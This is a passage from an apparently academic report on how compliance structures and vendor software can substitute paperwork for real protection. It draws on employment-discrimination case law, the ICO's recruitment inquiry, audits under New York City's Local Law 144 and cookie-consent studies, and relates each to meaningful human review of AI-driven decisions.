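In the third stage, companies build what Edelman called symbolic structures: anti-discrimination policies, diversity offices, training courses and grievance procedures. These structures can be useful, and Waldman accepts that a written policy may be a first step towards changing how a company behaves. But a company can also appoint a diversity officer without giving her any power, or set up a review board that rejects every complaint. The structures spread quickly because professionals copied them from one another. Software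 vendors can spread them even faster, because a new template reaches every customer at once.

Next, managerial values enter the law, a stage Edelman called managerialization. An employee who believes she was passed over because of her sex goes first to a diversity officer, then perhaps to an internal panel. The procedure resembles a court's but has few of its protections, and the people applying the law work for the employer. *When "Best Practices" Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015) also cites research showing that managers recast racism and sexism as personality conflicts and widened "diversity" to include differences in dress. A bank could similarly treat a complaint about an unfair refusal as a customer-service ticket with a target closing time.

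Employers' internal complaint procedures affect whether employees claim their rights. Some employees give up after an internal panel turns them down. Others never use the procedure because they distrust it, and the employer's lawyers later hold that against them. Krieger and colleagues suggest that employees' own lawyers may discourage them from suing over harassment if they skipped the internal procedure. When cases reach court, the two sides tend to argue about the procedure and spend less time on what happened to the employee.

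In the last stage, judges come to defer to employers' procedures. At first they only mention that the employer has a grievance procedure. Later they treat the procedure as relevant to whether discrimination occurred, and eventually some treat its existence as sufficient evidence that no discrimination occurred.

Court decisions then encourage companies to build more of the same structures. In *Meritor Savings Bank v. Vinson* (1986), the Supreme Court held that a grievance procedure alone did not protect an employer from liability for sexual harassment, but suggested that a better procedure might. In 1998, *Faragher v. City of Boca Raton* established a defence for an employer who had taken reasonable care to prevent and correct harassment, if the employee had unreasonably failed to use the opportunities the employer provided. Waldman concludes from these cases that a precise rule about procedure,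 like vague wording, can let a company avoid the law's purpose.

Edelman's theory is less relevant to AI oversight where the law itself requires a structure. American anti-discrimination statutes do not require grievance procedures or diversity offices, so a judge who relies on them is substituting them for the legal test. The AI Act does require some structures, so a court that checks whether a loan officer can override a score is applying Article 14(4)(d) as written. The theory is more relevant to requirements that a structure alone cannot satisfy, such as the competence and authority of reviewers under Article 26 or meaningful involvement under data-protection law.

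### What judges wrote in 1,024 opinions

In *When organizations rule*, Edelman, Krieger and colleagues (2011) tested the theory's last stage on a random sample of 1,024 federal employment-discrimination opinions from 1965 to 1999. They found that deference increased over the period. Krieger and colleagues later used the same data to examine who won.

The researchers sorted the decisions in the legal database Westlaw by date and sampled every fiftieth. Trained law students then recorded how the judge in each case treated 45 types of structure, from harassment policies to employee handbooks. The researchers counted deference only where a judge used a structure as evidence of non-discrimination without examining whether it was adequate, mentioned the question without analyzing it, or admitted that the structure was inadequate and relied on it anyway. They did not count opinions with even minimal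 analysis as deferential, so the figures are a lower bound.

*Grubb v. W. A. Foote Memorial Hospital* (1984) shows judicial deference in practice. The hospital said it had dismissed Grubb in a workforce reduction, though he was the only person who lost his job. A lower court found race discrimination, but the appeals court reversed and noted that he had not used the hospital's grievance procedure, although the personnel director had told him it would be "useless". In *Leopold v. Baccarat* (2000), the employer's policy required a woman to report harassment to her supervisor, who was the alleged harasser. The judge acknowledged this but wrote that "any reasonable policy will do" and ruled for the employer.

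Other judges examined employers' rules more closely. In *McDowell v. Mississippi Power & Light* (1986), a woman married to a colleague had lost a promotion, and the company cited its rule against nepotism in its defense. The court ruled in her favor, finding that the company had not applied the rule to many men whose wives worked there and that her promotion would not have broken it.

In the federal trial courts, deference appeared in 20 to 30% of opinions during the 1970s and 1980s and in more than 35% by 1999. In the appeals courts, it rose from zero before 1980 to almost 30% by the mid-1990s. After controls for the type of case, the parties and the year, each structure that a judge deferred to was associated with a drop in the employee's odds of winning anything, to about a third of what they would otherwise have been. For an employee with the sample's average chance of 43%, that would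 mean a chance of about 20%. The drop was only slightly larger when the judge had examined the structure and found it adequate.

This doesn't prove that deference caused the defeats, because a judge who has already decided for the employer may cite its procedures to justify the result. Krieger and colleagues offer some evidence against that explanation. The association was strongest among liberal judges, who are generally more favourable to employees, and it held when they compared opinions by the same judge. It also held in rulings on employers' requests for judgment without a trial, where judges may not draw inferences against the employee. But the strength of the evidence in each case is hard to control for, and a judge facing a weak claim has less reason to examine the employer's procedures closely.

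The 2011 study also found that judges were most likely to defer when the employee lacked clout and when the legal theory required them to rule on something unobservable about the employer, such as a manager's motive. Judges deferred more often in cases that depended on intent than in harassment cases, even though the Supreme Court had made procedures legally relevant to harassment. Whether a loan officer really considered an application is about as hard to observe as a manager's motive. If the pattern carries over, judges will find approval logs most persuasive as evidence that a person really considered the decision, which is what the logs are worst at showing.

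Some of the American structures worked. Krieger and colleagues cite earlier research on agreements between employers and the federal office that supervises government contractors, which set goals and timetables for hiring or promoting women and minorities. These agreements increased the numbers of both among managers, while diversity training, diversity evaluations and networking programmes did little. The agreements held employers accountable for a result, which a training course doesn't do. In AI oversight, the closest equivalent would be a target for the share of AI errors that human reviewers catch.

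### Why buyers end up paying for the record

Courts and regulators are only part of the explanation. Even a company that might buy careful oversight has difficulty telling which product delivers it. During a sales demonstration, a bank can check that the override button works and that the log exports neatly, but not what share of errors reviewers will catch, because that depends on the bank's own staff, caseload and applicants. A vendor whose product doubled that share would have trouble proving it to a buyer who was also considering a cheaper product with the same buttons. Vendors are therefore pushed to compete on price, speed and how the record looks.

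Some buyers may also prefer not to know how many errors their reviewers catch. At the illustrative bank whose officers reversed two of 50 wrong refusals, a proper test would produce a record of a 4% catch rate, which the bank's lawyers would not want to give to a regulator.

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) explains how paying people for measured results can lead them to neglect other parts of their work. Its first example is the dispute over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics argued that teachers would drop activities that promote curiosity, creative thinking and good writing to drill whatever was on the test. Piece rates create the same problem in factories, where workers paid per item have a reason to let quality slip or neglect their machines.

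In the model, an agent divides effort between several tasks, and the principal, who pays for the work, sees only imperfect signals of how much effort went into each. Take two tasks, keeping records (effort *r*) and judging cases (effort *j*). A simplified version of the model, without the risk that the signals are wrong, has the agent choosing *r* and *j* to maximise

*a·r + b·j − C(r + j)*

where *a* and *b* are the rewards for each unit of effort, and *C* is the cost to the agent of the total. If nobody can measure judging, *b* is zero. Any positive reward for record-keeping then draws all the effort into records, because an hour of judging costs the agent just as much and pays nothing.

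Holmstrom and Milgrom show that the best contract can therefore be a fixed wage, even if the principal can measure one of the tasks well. If *a* is also zero, an agent who is willing to do some work for its own sake has no financial reason to neglect the judging. More generally, rewarding one activity becomes less desirable as the others competing for the agent's time get harder to measure.

They also find that it can help to give the easily measured tasks to one person and the rest to another. For AI oversight, this is a point in the vendors' favour. Software that writes the log automatically relieves the loan officer of record-keeping and could leave him more time for the file. The benefit disappears if his manager uses the same software to count how many cases he closes in an hour.

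The same problem arises between a regulator and a bank. The regulator can't offer the bank a fixed wage, but it can choose what to inspect. Suppose a bank has 50,000 cases a year to review, and its reviewers cost €40 an hour. Approving each case in one minute takes 833 hours and costs about €33,000, while reviewing each for twelve minutes takes 10,000 hours and costs €400,000. Both leave the same entry in the log. If inspectors read only the log, the bank saves about €367,000 a year with one-minute approvals, and raising the fine for a missing log doesn't change that.

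Now suppose a regulator sometimes tests real performance, and failing costs the bank €5 million in fines, repairs and lost business. The one-minute version is still cheaper unless

*chance of a test × €5,000,000 > €367,000*

so the chance has to exceed about 7% a year. A regulator responsible for 1,000 such banks would have to test more than 73 of them annually. For Article 14 the chance is zero until December 2027.

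The calculation assumes that the bank cares only about its expected costs and can choose only a quick review or a careful one, not a five-minute review in between. It also assumes that the quick review always fails the test and the careful one always passes, which overstates the reliability of both the test and the careful reviewers. If the quick review failed 80% of the time and the careful one 20%, the threshold would rise to about 12%.

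The most questionable assumption is that the bank gains nothing from catching errors. If 5% of the 50,000 cases are wrong refusals, and careful review catches half of them while quick review catches almost none, the bank gains about 1,250 good customers. At a profit of around €300 each, careful review would pay for itself even if no regulator required it. An employer that wrongly rejects a job applicant has less incentive to catch the error, since it can usually hire someone nearly as good and the applicant bears most of the loss. The economic argument is therefore strongest where mistakes hurt people outside the company and cost the company very little.

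### The case for leaving the law open

Writers on collaborative governance, sometimes called new governance, see advantages in vague law. They want regulators to set broad aims and work with companies on how to meet them. Regulators rarely know enough about a new technology to write good detailed rules, and a company can stop once it has met a detailed rule. If the law required twelve minutes of review per case, a bank would have little reason to ask whether difficult applications need thirty. A bank with a duty to oversee "effectively" is unsure how much is enough, so it may hire someone senior to work out what regulators and the public will expect. That person can then argue for protections that no rule yet requires.

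The best-known evidence for this view comes from privacy. For *Privacy on the Books and on the Ground*, Bamberger and Mulligan interviewed chief privacy officers whom their peers had identified as leaders. They accept that critics were largely right to call the text of American privacy law weak, incomplete and confusing. Inside companies, however, the older approach to privacy, which consisted mostly of process such as notices and consent forms, had been supplemented. They found growing attention to substance, by which they mean preventing uses of data that would violate consumers' expectations.

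Bamberger and Mulligan attribute the change to several pressures acting together. The Federal Trade Commission had become a privacy regulator, advocates had gained influence, customers and journalists were punishing bad behaviour, and privacy had become a profession. They warn that new laws built around individual consent could displace these protections or remove the flexibility that lets them develop.

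The theory is plausible in the case of a bank. A head of model risk who wants to plant known errors among real applications, to test whether reviewers catch them, can tell the board that no authority has ever accepted a stop button as sufficient. A precise statute that required only a stop button would weaken her case.

The law may also become less vague over time. Waldman reports that another law professor, Margot Kaminski, argues that open terms in the GDPR become clear when read with official guidance, and that the law is supposed to work this way. The British regulator's draft criteria for human reviewers fit her description, since they define "meaningful" much more fully than the statute does.

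Defenders of collaborative governance do not assume that companies want to protect people. Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, has a review of Bamberger and Mulligan's study of privacy decisions at two US government departments. According to the review, compliance inside a corporation is a "secondary mandate", at best unrelated to the main economic goal and at worst in conflict with it, a view Edelman could have agreed with. Bamberger, a leading advocate of flexible regulation, is also wary of leaving compliance to software and has written about the problems of automated compliance technology. According to Bradley's (2009) review of that work, *Better (or Worse?) Risk Management Through Technology*, he recommends more transparency, regulators with better technical expertise, and recognition of the importance of human judgment.

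Critics doubt that regulators can do what the theory requires of them. *Privacy, Practice, and Performance*, a later article by Waldman, argues that collaboration needs a public authority strong enough to act as a "backdrop threat", and that an authority loses the ability to threaten companies when it relies on them for expertise. His example is the FTC, which meets regularly with industry representatives and settles almost all its cases. He also cites Kaminski's warning that rules built from industry practice tend to favour the practices of the richest and most dominant firms. A small lender could be held to a standard that large banks designed around software only they can afford.

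### Where the theories predict different things

| If this happens | Legal endogeneity predicts | Collaborative governance predicts |
|---|---|---|
| A regulator publishes demanding guidance on human review | Vendors add fields and documents; catch rates barely move | Companies change caseloads and training, and some go further than the guidance |
| A bank appoints a senior officer for AI oversight | The officer manages legal risk and has little say over staffing | The officer wins time and authority for reviewers |
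| Refused applicants sue | Courts accept approval logs without asking whether reviewers caught errors | Courts and regulators hold weaker companies to the practice of the best ones |
| A company does more than the law requires | It produces more documentation | It runs tests that no rule demands, such as planted errors |

Much of what a company can easily show an outsider is consistent with either real protection or the appearance of it. A bank might buy a governance platform, train its officers and keep a fuller log in either case. To tell which it is, an outsider would need to know what happens to wrong decisions, or at least how long reviewers spend on a case and how often they change the result.

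The two theories largely agree on some questions. Under both, rules that require only paperwork are unlikely to achieve much. Collaborative governance also depends on companies having something to fear, whether a regulator, a newspaper or their own customers. The cost example shows roughly how much fear is enough, and a bad enough newspaper story about the bank's refusals could cost it as much as the €5 million test.

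Neither body of research measures how often each outcome occurs. Edelman and her colleagues counted how judges reasoned in written opinions, which most discrimination complaints never produce. They did not count how many employers' procedures were hollow, and some employers who benefited from deference may have had good ones. Bamberger and Mulligan chose privacy officers with strong reputations, so their interviews can show that some companies protect privacy beyond the legal minimum, but not how many do. Both theories could be right about different companies. A large bank under constant supervision may do more than the law requires, while a small recruitment agency may buy a template and upload a policy.

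## Interviews and inquiries among buyers, sellers and auditors

Waldman based his account of privacy compliance partly on conversations with the companies that sell it. He did his fieldwork from about 2017 to 2019, when the GDPR was new, and published it in 2019 and 2020, so his evidence is old and comes from a related market. A British inquiry into recruitment tools and several studies of a New York City law on hiring software are more recent and deal with AI directly.

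### What privacy vendors were selling

In an article for the University of Chicago blog ProMarket, Waldman reports that the IAPP profiled 51 privacy-technology vendors in 2017 and 192 a year later, though some of the added vendors may be ones the IAPP had missed in 2017. Buying from such firms was the second most popular strategy for privacy compliance in 2017, as companies prepared for the GDPR.

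Waldman attended industry conferences and product demonstrations, interviewed vendors' executives and representatives, and surveyed vendors and privacy professionals. He worried that survey respondents would describe themselves too favorably, so he also joined webinars and read the blogs and trade journals that the industry uses to reach its customers.

He found that almost 72% of vendors at some point presented their products as achieving GDPR compliance in general. Most of the products covered at most two or three of the regulation's many requirements. The article does not give the number of vendors behind the percentage, and "at some point" is a loose test, since one careless sentence in a brochure would count. JLINC Labs, a company with 13 employees and no lawyers, even advertised technology that "makes it easy to comply with any data-related legislation". FairWarning, which sold to health-care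 providers, was more careful. It claimed to address five elements of a US health-privacy audit fully and 26 partially, so a buyer could see that work remained.

Waldman thinks privacy staff are easy to persuade because they fear large fines and are unsure what the law requires. A bank's head of compliance is in a similar position with Article 14. Waldman also objects that engineers are making legal judgements without legal training. A developer who decides that one click counts as human review has interpreted a statute, and the applicant whose loan the bank refused will never see that interpretation. Waldman argues that this undermines due process because the public cannot follow the reasoning behind the rule.

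Waldman's further objection concerns company size. Large companies can test products before they buy, bargain for changes and take the best ones, and he expects them to shape the law to suit themselves. His interviews could not test this prediction. He also accepts that vendors can help start-ups do things they could not do alone. His concern begins when a product stops helping a company follow the law and starts to build in a particular interpretation of it. That concern would apply to software that marks a case "human reviewed" after a single click, but not to software that stores every override.

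### Why privacy officers and engineers gave different accounts

Bamberger and Mulligan's interviews with chief privacy officers were much more encouraging. According to Waldman's summary, the officers treated legal rules as a minimum, and several described themselves as stewards of data with a responsibility to consumers.

The choice of interviewees probably explains much of the disagreement. Waldman counts nine leading privacy professionals in Bamberger and Mulligan's research, and people tend to earn that reputation by doing more than the law demands, or by talking well about privacy. By comparison, his LinkedIn search in December 2018 found 47,164 people who listed a management job in privacy, though he called this an imperfect measure. Waldman's own sample has the opposite bias, because salespeople exaggerate and a study of their claims can make an industry look worse than its products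 are.

People in different jobs may also describe the same company differently. In an earlier project, Waldman interviewed engineers and found that many made privacy decisions case by case and prioritized speed and efficiency. Privacy officers thought about trust, while engineers thought about which choices to put on a screen. An officer could therefore honestly describe a policy that the engineers were not carrying out. At the invented bank, the head of model risk might sincerely describe a careful review of every refusal, while a loan officer might describe having 200 files to get through by Friday.

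Interviews like these are good evidence of how people understand a legal duty and why they choose what they buy. They cannot establish what share of errors human reviewers catch, even if everyone answers honestly, because a reviewer such as a loan officer does not know about the errors he missed.

### What British employers believed about their reviewers

The ICO's *Recruitment rewired* compares employers' beliefs with evidence of what their staff did. It draws on conversations between March 2025 and January 2026, not on an audit or investigation. Employers mostly used the tools early in hiring, to score CVs, written answers, video interviews or behavioural games before a candidate had met anyone.

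They usually argued that a human was involved because a hiring manager had to look at the scores, generally on a dashboard, and manually select the candidates for the next stage. Most of them therefore classed the software as decision support, but the ICO found that they could not consistently show how they stopped managers from relying too heavily on the scores when there were many applications.

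The ICO illustrates the problem with a tool that rates each candidate red, amber or green. The manager can open every candidate's answers and has been trained to review all the scores, but in practice she concentrates on the greens, looks at some of the ambers and glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO treats those rejections as solely automated. The employer could still upload a genuine training record, dashboard screenshot and log of the manager's clicks.

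The same procedure can treat two applicants for the same job differently. A person weighs the successful candidate's answers but only confirms the rejected candidate's score. A compliance officer who checked the process by following a few successful applications would see human involvement every time.

The ICO's *Key findings* describes a company that receives around 10,000 applications a year for 100 apprentice and graduate jobs. Spending three minutes on each would take one person 500 hours, or about 13 weeks of full-time work. Employers told the regulator that the tools reduced the time it took to hire, and much of that saving would disappear if managers read every application.

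The ICO's *Understanding how meaningful human involvement applies* gives the example of a tool that rejects every candidate below a pass mark by automatic email and ranks the rest. Managers interview the top candidates, then reject the others by hand without considering every application. The ICO counts both sets of rejections as solely automated, even though managers made the second set. Only the decisions that follow a face-to-face interview fall outside the rules on solely automated decisions.

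Because employers mistakenly thought a person was deciding, they had not put in place the safeguards that the law requires for automated decisions. Some privacy notices gave only general information about the tools or referred candidates to another company's privacy policy. Many employers did have ordinary procedures for contesting a hiring decision and having a person review it, which the ICO called a good basis to build on. A few also regularly reviewed outcomes for bias.

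In an earlier audit of companies that develop recruitment software, the ICO noted that many did not design or market their tools to make decisions, but employers were using them that way anyway. Suppliers had some part in this, because they can sell a ranked dashboard as "decision support" and leave the customer to find the staff time for people to make the decisions themselves. The ICO wants developers to review their designs and marketing, but it leaves legal responsibility with the employer.

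The ICO's inquiry names no tools and did not cover outcomes, so it cannot show whether some dashboards lead to better reviews than others or how many good candidates the managers rejected. The ICO also gives no count of unread applications. It says it often saw evidence "suggesting" that managers were unlikely to review low-scoring candidates, which is weaker than having watched the managers or examined their logs.

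Other employers apparently don't claim that humans review their decisions. The ICO cites a survey by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37% of 1,000 British human-resources and recruitment professionals said they fully automated rejections. The ICO's inquiry seems to have changed some practices. MLex's *UK companies told to review use of automated decision-making in recruitment* (2026) reports that, according to the ICO, 16 companies had acted on its recommendations.

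### The threshold in New York's hiring law

In New York City, an employer's view of how much its staff rely on a score can determine whether a law applies. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 144 of 2021* (2021), which took effect in July 2023, restricts automated employment decision tools, meaning software that scores or screens people for hiring or promotion, but does not require human oversight. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, explains in *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) that employers may not use such a tool unless they ensure a bias audit was done and give the required notices. An independent auditor must repeat the audit every year, and the employer must publish a summary.

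The law covers a tool only if it serves to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains that the agency's rules recognise three ways of meeting that test: the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion based on human judgment or other factors.

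Suppose a recruiter gives a software score 40% of the weight in a decision, the CV 30% and a writing sample 30%. The score outweighs each of the other factors, so the law applies. If the recruiter gives the score 33%, the CV 34% and the writing sample 33%, the law doesn't apply. The software is the same in both cases, and hardly any hiring manager could say which set of weights she uses. An employer that wants to avoid an audit can write a policy stating that managers treat the score as one of several equally important factors.

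Vendors and employers helped to keep that threshold in place. *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) analysed the 46 public comments from the final round of rule-making. Civil-society groups frequently asked the agency to drop the "substantially assist" test, because employers could use it to declare themselves exempt. Industry commenters wanted to keep the test, and the agency kept it. The New York Civil Liberties Union (NYCLU, 2023) testified that the proposed rules "would stymie the law's mandate". Some of the research team had commented on the civil-society side, but interviewees who knew how the law was drafted gave a similar account, saying that AI vendors and large employers had lobbied to weaken the definition.

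### What the auditors said

The same law created a new market for audits. Groves and colleagues sent 42 invitations and interviewed 17 experts and practitioners between July 2023 and January 2024. Some auditors with published reports declined, and the large management consultancies were not selling these audits at the time, so the interviews mostly reflect smaller, specialised firms.

Interviewees disagreed about what an auditor was. Some prepared companies for an audit, some carried it out, some advised on fixing the problems found, and some certified that another firm had done the audit properly. The law requires an auditor to have no financial stake in the result, but the city does not license or accredit auditors. Many interviewees had audited companies they already worked with. Some employers had used their own staff to do the audit, reasoning that another department counted as independent.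 Two interviewees contrasted this with financial auditing, where American law bars a company's independent auditor from selling it certain other services.

The incentives were similar to those in the rest of the compliance market. Two interviewees said that wider work on responsible AI was more lucrative than the audit, which a client might buy once a year. They preferred to help clients become "audit ready", partly because they could sell the same preparation again for EU laws. The audit law gives job candidates no say in choosing the auditor. One of the two interviewees said that candidates' needs are very different from a company's, and that the interviewee's firm did not think it had to satisfy both.

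Auditors also had trouble getting data. The law puts its duties on employers, but the vendor often holds the records an audit needs, and some interviewees said confidentiality agreements denied them access. One said the official guidance gave so little detail on sampling that a dishonest auditor could easily "pick rows that would give stellar results". Another described a client that had no data on applicants' sex and assumed an even split, because the US population is about half male and half female. An audit based on that assumption could not detect sex discrimination.

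Auditors decided much of what the rules left open. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city largely left them to decide how to get access to an algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), by practitioners who publish audits under the law, says that they derived their audit criteria from the legislation and their own experience. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) describe software from Eticas, an auditing company, that adapts its wider method for auditing bias to the New York requirements. Although the company sells this software, they also identify weaknesses in the requirements, including the choice of metrics and the reliability of the data.

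Several interviewees thought the audits did some good. One said the law had made clients think about responsible AI, and another said a written account of a system helped staff see that they could have a say in how their company used it. A third compared the law to the first pancake, which always comes out badly but is needed for the later ones. These benefits are plausible, but the people who described them sell the audits, and no interviewee could show that hiring had become fairer.

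### Counting the audits

In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 students act as job seekers and search the websites of 391 employers about five months after the law took effect. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (about 5%) and notices about the tools from 13 (about 3%).

The other 95% were not necessarily breaking the law. An employer without a published audit might use no such tool, have decided that its tool fell outside the definition, or still be looking for an auditor. It might also have commissioned an audit and kept it private, or put it on a page that nobody could find. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". Outsiders can count the employers that say they are covered and have complied, but not violations, because each employer decides whether the law applies to it and there is no formal procedure for challenging that decision.

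Some employers also had a financial reason to keep quiet. The highest fine for a single continuing violation is $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year. A published audit showing that a tool rejected far more women than men could help applicants or federal regulators bring a discrimination case that costs the employer much more.

The audits report an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's ratio is 0.4 divided by 0.5, or 0.8. That meets the "four-fifths rule", a rule of thumb by which American regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a first sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio and does not require an employer to stop using a tool with a low one.

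*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) reports that 96% of the 386 ratios in Wright and colleagues' sample of audits were above 0.8. The tools may be that even-handed, but employers with bad results may also have chosen not to publish them.

Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find up to November 2024. They found 116, in 44 reports. These covered about 2% of the Fortune 500, or roughly ten companies, while more than 98% of the Fortune 500 use applicant-tracking software, according to an industry report. Not all such software falls under the law, so the gap between the two figures overstates any failure to comply. Some employers and auditors posted each new audit at the old web address, which erased the previous year's results.

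The published ratios were often less reassuring than they looked, because many applicants do not state their sex or race. Suppose the tool in the example above also rejected 20 applicants who did not state their sex. If all 20 were women, the tool advanced 40 of 120 women, and the ratio falls from 0.8 to 0.67. Gerchick and colleagues found that most audits reported no ratio below four-fifths, but that missing data could often hide one.

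Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* reports that some employers gave up the tools altogether, even without enforcement. Audit counts can't capture this possible effect of the law. Applicants to those companies may have had their applications read by a person instead, though that person may have been tired and had hundreds of CVs to read.

### The state examines the city's enforcement

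In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how New York City enforced Local Law 144 between July 2023 and June 2025. According to DLA Piper, the review called enforcement "ineffective". The comptroller's staff called the city's 311 hotline to complain about hiring tools, and 75% of their calls never reached the enforcement agency. One caller was told to complain to the employer instead, according to *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, which Timko and Schmidt wrote for a consultancy that sells audits of these tools. The agency relied mainly on complaints to enforce the law and had never examined why it received so few.

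The agency had also reviewed documents from 32 companies that had published audits, and found one problem. The comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations at the same companies, involving the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how the companies had posted the results. The agency had a formal workbook for such reviews and could have consulted the city's technology office, but it used neither.

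The 32 names came from lists that researchers at Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled from published audits. The review therefore could not test any employer's claim that the law did not cover it. Wright and colleagues had believed that the agency had no power to investigate on its own initiative. According to Timko and Schmidt, the comptroller found that the law allowed proactive enforcement but that the agency rarely used it.

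In its reply, the agency said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and blamed limited resources for its reliance on complaints. The lack of evidence is a weak defence, because an agency that does not look for violations will not find many. The agency accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It refused to research the low number of complaints, to set up a process for finding violations without them, or to investigate fully the potential violations the comptroller had identified.

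The agency accepted a recommendation to use interviews and demonstrations of the tools where appropriate. This could matter more than the paperwork, because an inspector who watches a manager work through a list of candidates can see whether she opens the low-scoring applications, which a published audit would not show.

In response to the comptroller's criticism, the law firm DLA Piper tells employers not to assume that a vendor's audit is compliant, and suggests that outside lawyers carry out a "privileged review", meaning one protected by lawyer-client confidentiality. Such a review may well lead an employer to correct a bad audit, but applicants would not learn what the lawyers found.

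The agency has since become more aggressive in general. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (November 2026) credits Sam Levine, the agency's commissioner for the past ten months, with adding money and staff and bringing an enforcement-oriented approach from the Federal Trade Commission. If he applies that approach to hiring software, employers who decided the law did not cover them may have to show an official how much weight their managers give the score.

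## Measurements of cookie-consent software

Cookie banners are easier for outsiders to study than the work of a bank's loan officers, because anyone with a browser can test one. Researchers have tested thousands since the GDPR took effect in 2018. Many banners come from consent management platforms, software that shows the banner and records each visitor's choice. The suppliers of this software belong to the privacy-technology industry whose vendors Waldman interviewed. Like the approval features in agent-building tools, their products turn a loosely worded legal standard into a button and record the click.

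### From the banner to the advertiser

A cookie is a small file that a website stores in a visitor's browser. Some cookies record what is in a shopping basket, while others let advertising companies recognise the same person on different sites. EU law requires a site to get consent before it stores the second kind, and under the GDPR that consent must be "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous".

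*Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues, 2020) describes how cookie-consent software works. When someone opens a page, the software checks their internet address and looks in the browser for an earlier choice. If it finds none, or the choice has expired, it shows a notice, records the response and passes it to the site's advertising systems. The notice can have three pages. The first has an "accept all" button and sometimes a "reject all" button, the second lists purposes such as marketing, and the third lists the companies that would receive the data.

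Many platforms send the visitor's choice in a format designed by IAB Europe, a trade body for online advertising. In *Do Cookie Banners Respect my Choice?*, Matte, Bielova and Santos (2019) decode one of these "consent strings" from a French website. It contains its creation time, a number identifying the platform, a list of permitted purposes and a list of permitted advertisers, numbered up to 556. An advertiser that receives the full lists can't tell from these fields whether the visitor clicked "accept", clicked "reject" or had not yet touched the banner. Similarly, a log entry that reads "human reviewed" doesn't show what the reviewer did.

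The website owner decides how the banner works, including whether "reject all" appears on the first page, which boxes start out ticked and which advertisers are on the list. The vendor supplies a default for each setting.

### The first scans

In September 2019, Nouwens and colleagues ran a program over the 10,000 most-visited websites in the UK and were able to read the banners on 680 that used one of five leading consent platforms. They checked three conditions that they considered the legal minimum: the visitor must do something to consent, rejecting everything must take no more clicks than accepting it, and no optional box may be ticked in advance. Only 80 sites, or 11.8%, met all three. Half the sites had no "reject all" button anywhere, and about one in six treated visiting the page as consent.

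| Platform | Sites | Treated inaction or ordinary browsing as consent | Ticked optional boxes in advance | Met all three conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuantCast | 279 | 0 | 90 | 73 |
| OneTrust | 165 | 118 | 108 | 3 |
| Cookiebot | 85 | 40 | 64 | 2 |
| Crownpeak | 83 | 37 | 67 | 0 |
| TrustArc | 68 | 26 | 53 | 2 |

All but seven of the sites that passed used QuantCast. Among the 401 sites on the other four platforms, the pass rate was 1.7%. But every vendor except Crownpeak had at least one customer that passed, so those products could be configured to meet the minimum. The program could not check wording, colour or whether the buttons worked, so at most 11.8% of these sites complied with the law.

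The same team then tested how much the layout matters. Forty people in the United States, most of them students, installed a browser extension that added consent notices to websites during their ordinary browsing. Each person answered 32 notices. When the team removed "reject all" from the first page, the share of notices that people accepted rose by 22 to 23 percentage points. Putting more detailed choices on the first page lowered acceptance by 8 to 20 points. In about 93% of interactions, people never went past the first page, and only 17 of the 1,280 answers approved a particular selection of purposes or companies.

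The sample was small, and the researchers had told participants to expect the notices, so the exact figures may not apply to ordinary visitors. The effect is large enough that its direction is hard to doubt. It also suggests a risk for AI oversight. If a screen shows a loan officer the score and an "approve" button but puts the applicant's file two clicks away, the officer might rarely open the file. The effect may be weaker in that setting, because loan officers are paid to read files, while people facing a cookie banner usually just want to get to the page.

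Nouwens and colleagues measured what the banners displayed, while Matte and colleagues looked at what the platforms stored. They visited 28,257 European websites, found 1,426 whose banners used IAB Europe's framework, and read the consent string before interacting with the banner. On 141 of those sites (10%), the string already recorded consent, although IAB Europe's policy required platforms to generate a signal only after a clear action by the user.

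The researchers did further tests on 560 sites in languages they could read. On 27 of them (5%), the platform recorded full acceptance after they had refused everything. Another 38 offered no way to refuse. Counting pre-ticked boxes as well, they found at least one suspected violation on 304 of the 560 sites (54%). They call the violations "suspected" because only a court could decide whether a site broke the law.

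The 5% rate of ignored refusals means that most platforms recorded a refusal correctly when the banner allowed one. But on 20 sites, the platform wrote a false consent into a shared cookie that other platforms and websites could read and rely on. Matte and colleagues studied the first version of the framework, which IAB Europe was already replacing.

### What the vendors supply by default

For *On dark patterns and manipulation of website publishers by CMPs*, Toth, Bielova and Roca (2022) installed ten services from five companies on empty websites to see what a website owner receives before changing anything. They chose the GDPR version whenever the software offered one and otherwise kept the defaults.

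Six of the ten default banners made "accept" more prominent than "reject". One free version of CookiePro, a OneTrust brand, showed no "reject" button by default. Another free version was the only service whose first page gave both buttons the same font, colour and size, but its second page put "allow all" at the top and "reject all" at the bottom.

Some vendors also filled in the list of advertisers. Quantcast's default list had 751 companies, and a site owner who wanted fewer had to remove them by hand. Adding Google's list of 641 more took one click. Cookiebot, Crownpeak and Cookie Script listed only the companies that a scan had found on the site or that the owner had added.

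Toth and colleagues acted as website owners themselves rather than observing real ones, so their experiment can't show how many owners keep the defaults. Among the QuantCast sites in the 2019 scan by Nouwens and colleagues, the median number of companies listed was 542, and so were the lower and upper quartiles. At least half the sites therefore listed exactly 542 companies. So many owners are unlikely to have independently chosen the same number of advertising partners, so most of them probably kept the default list.

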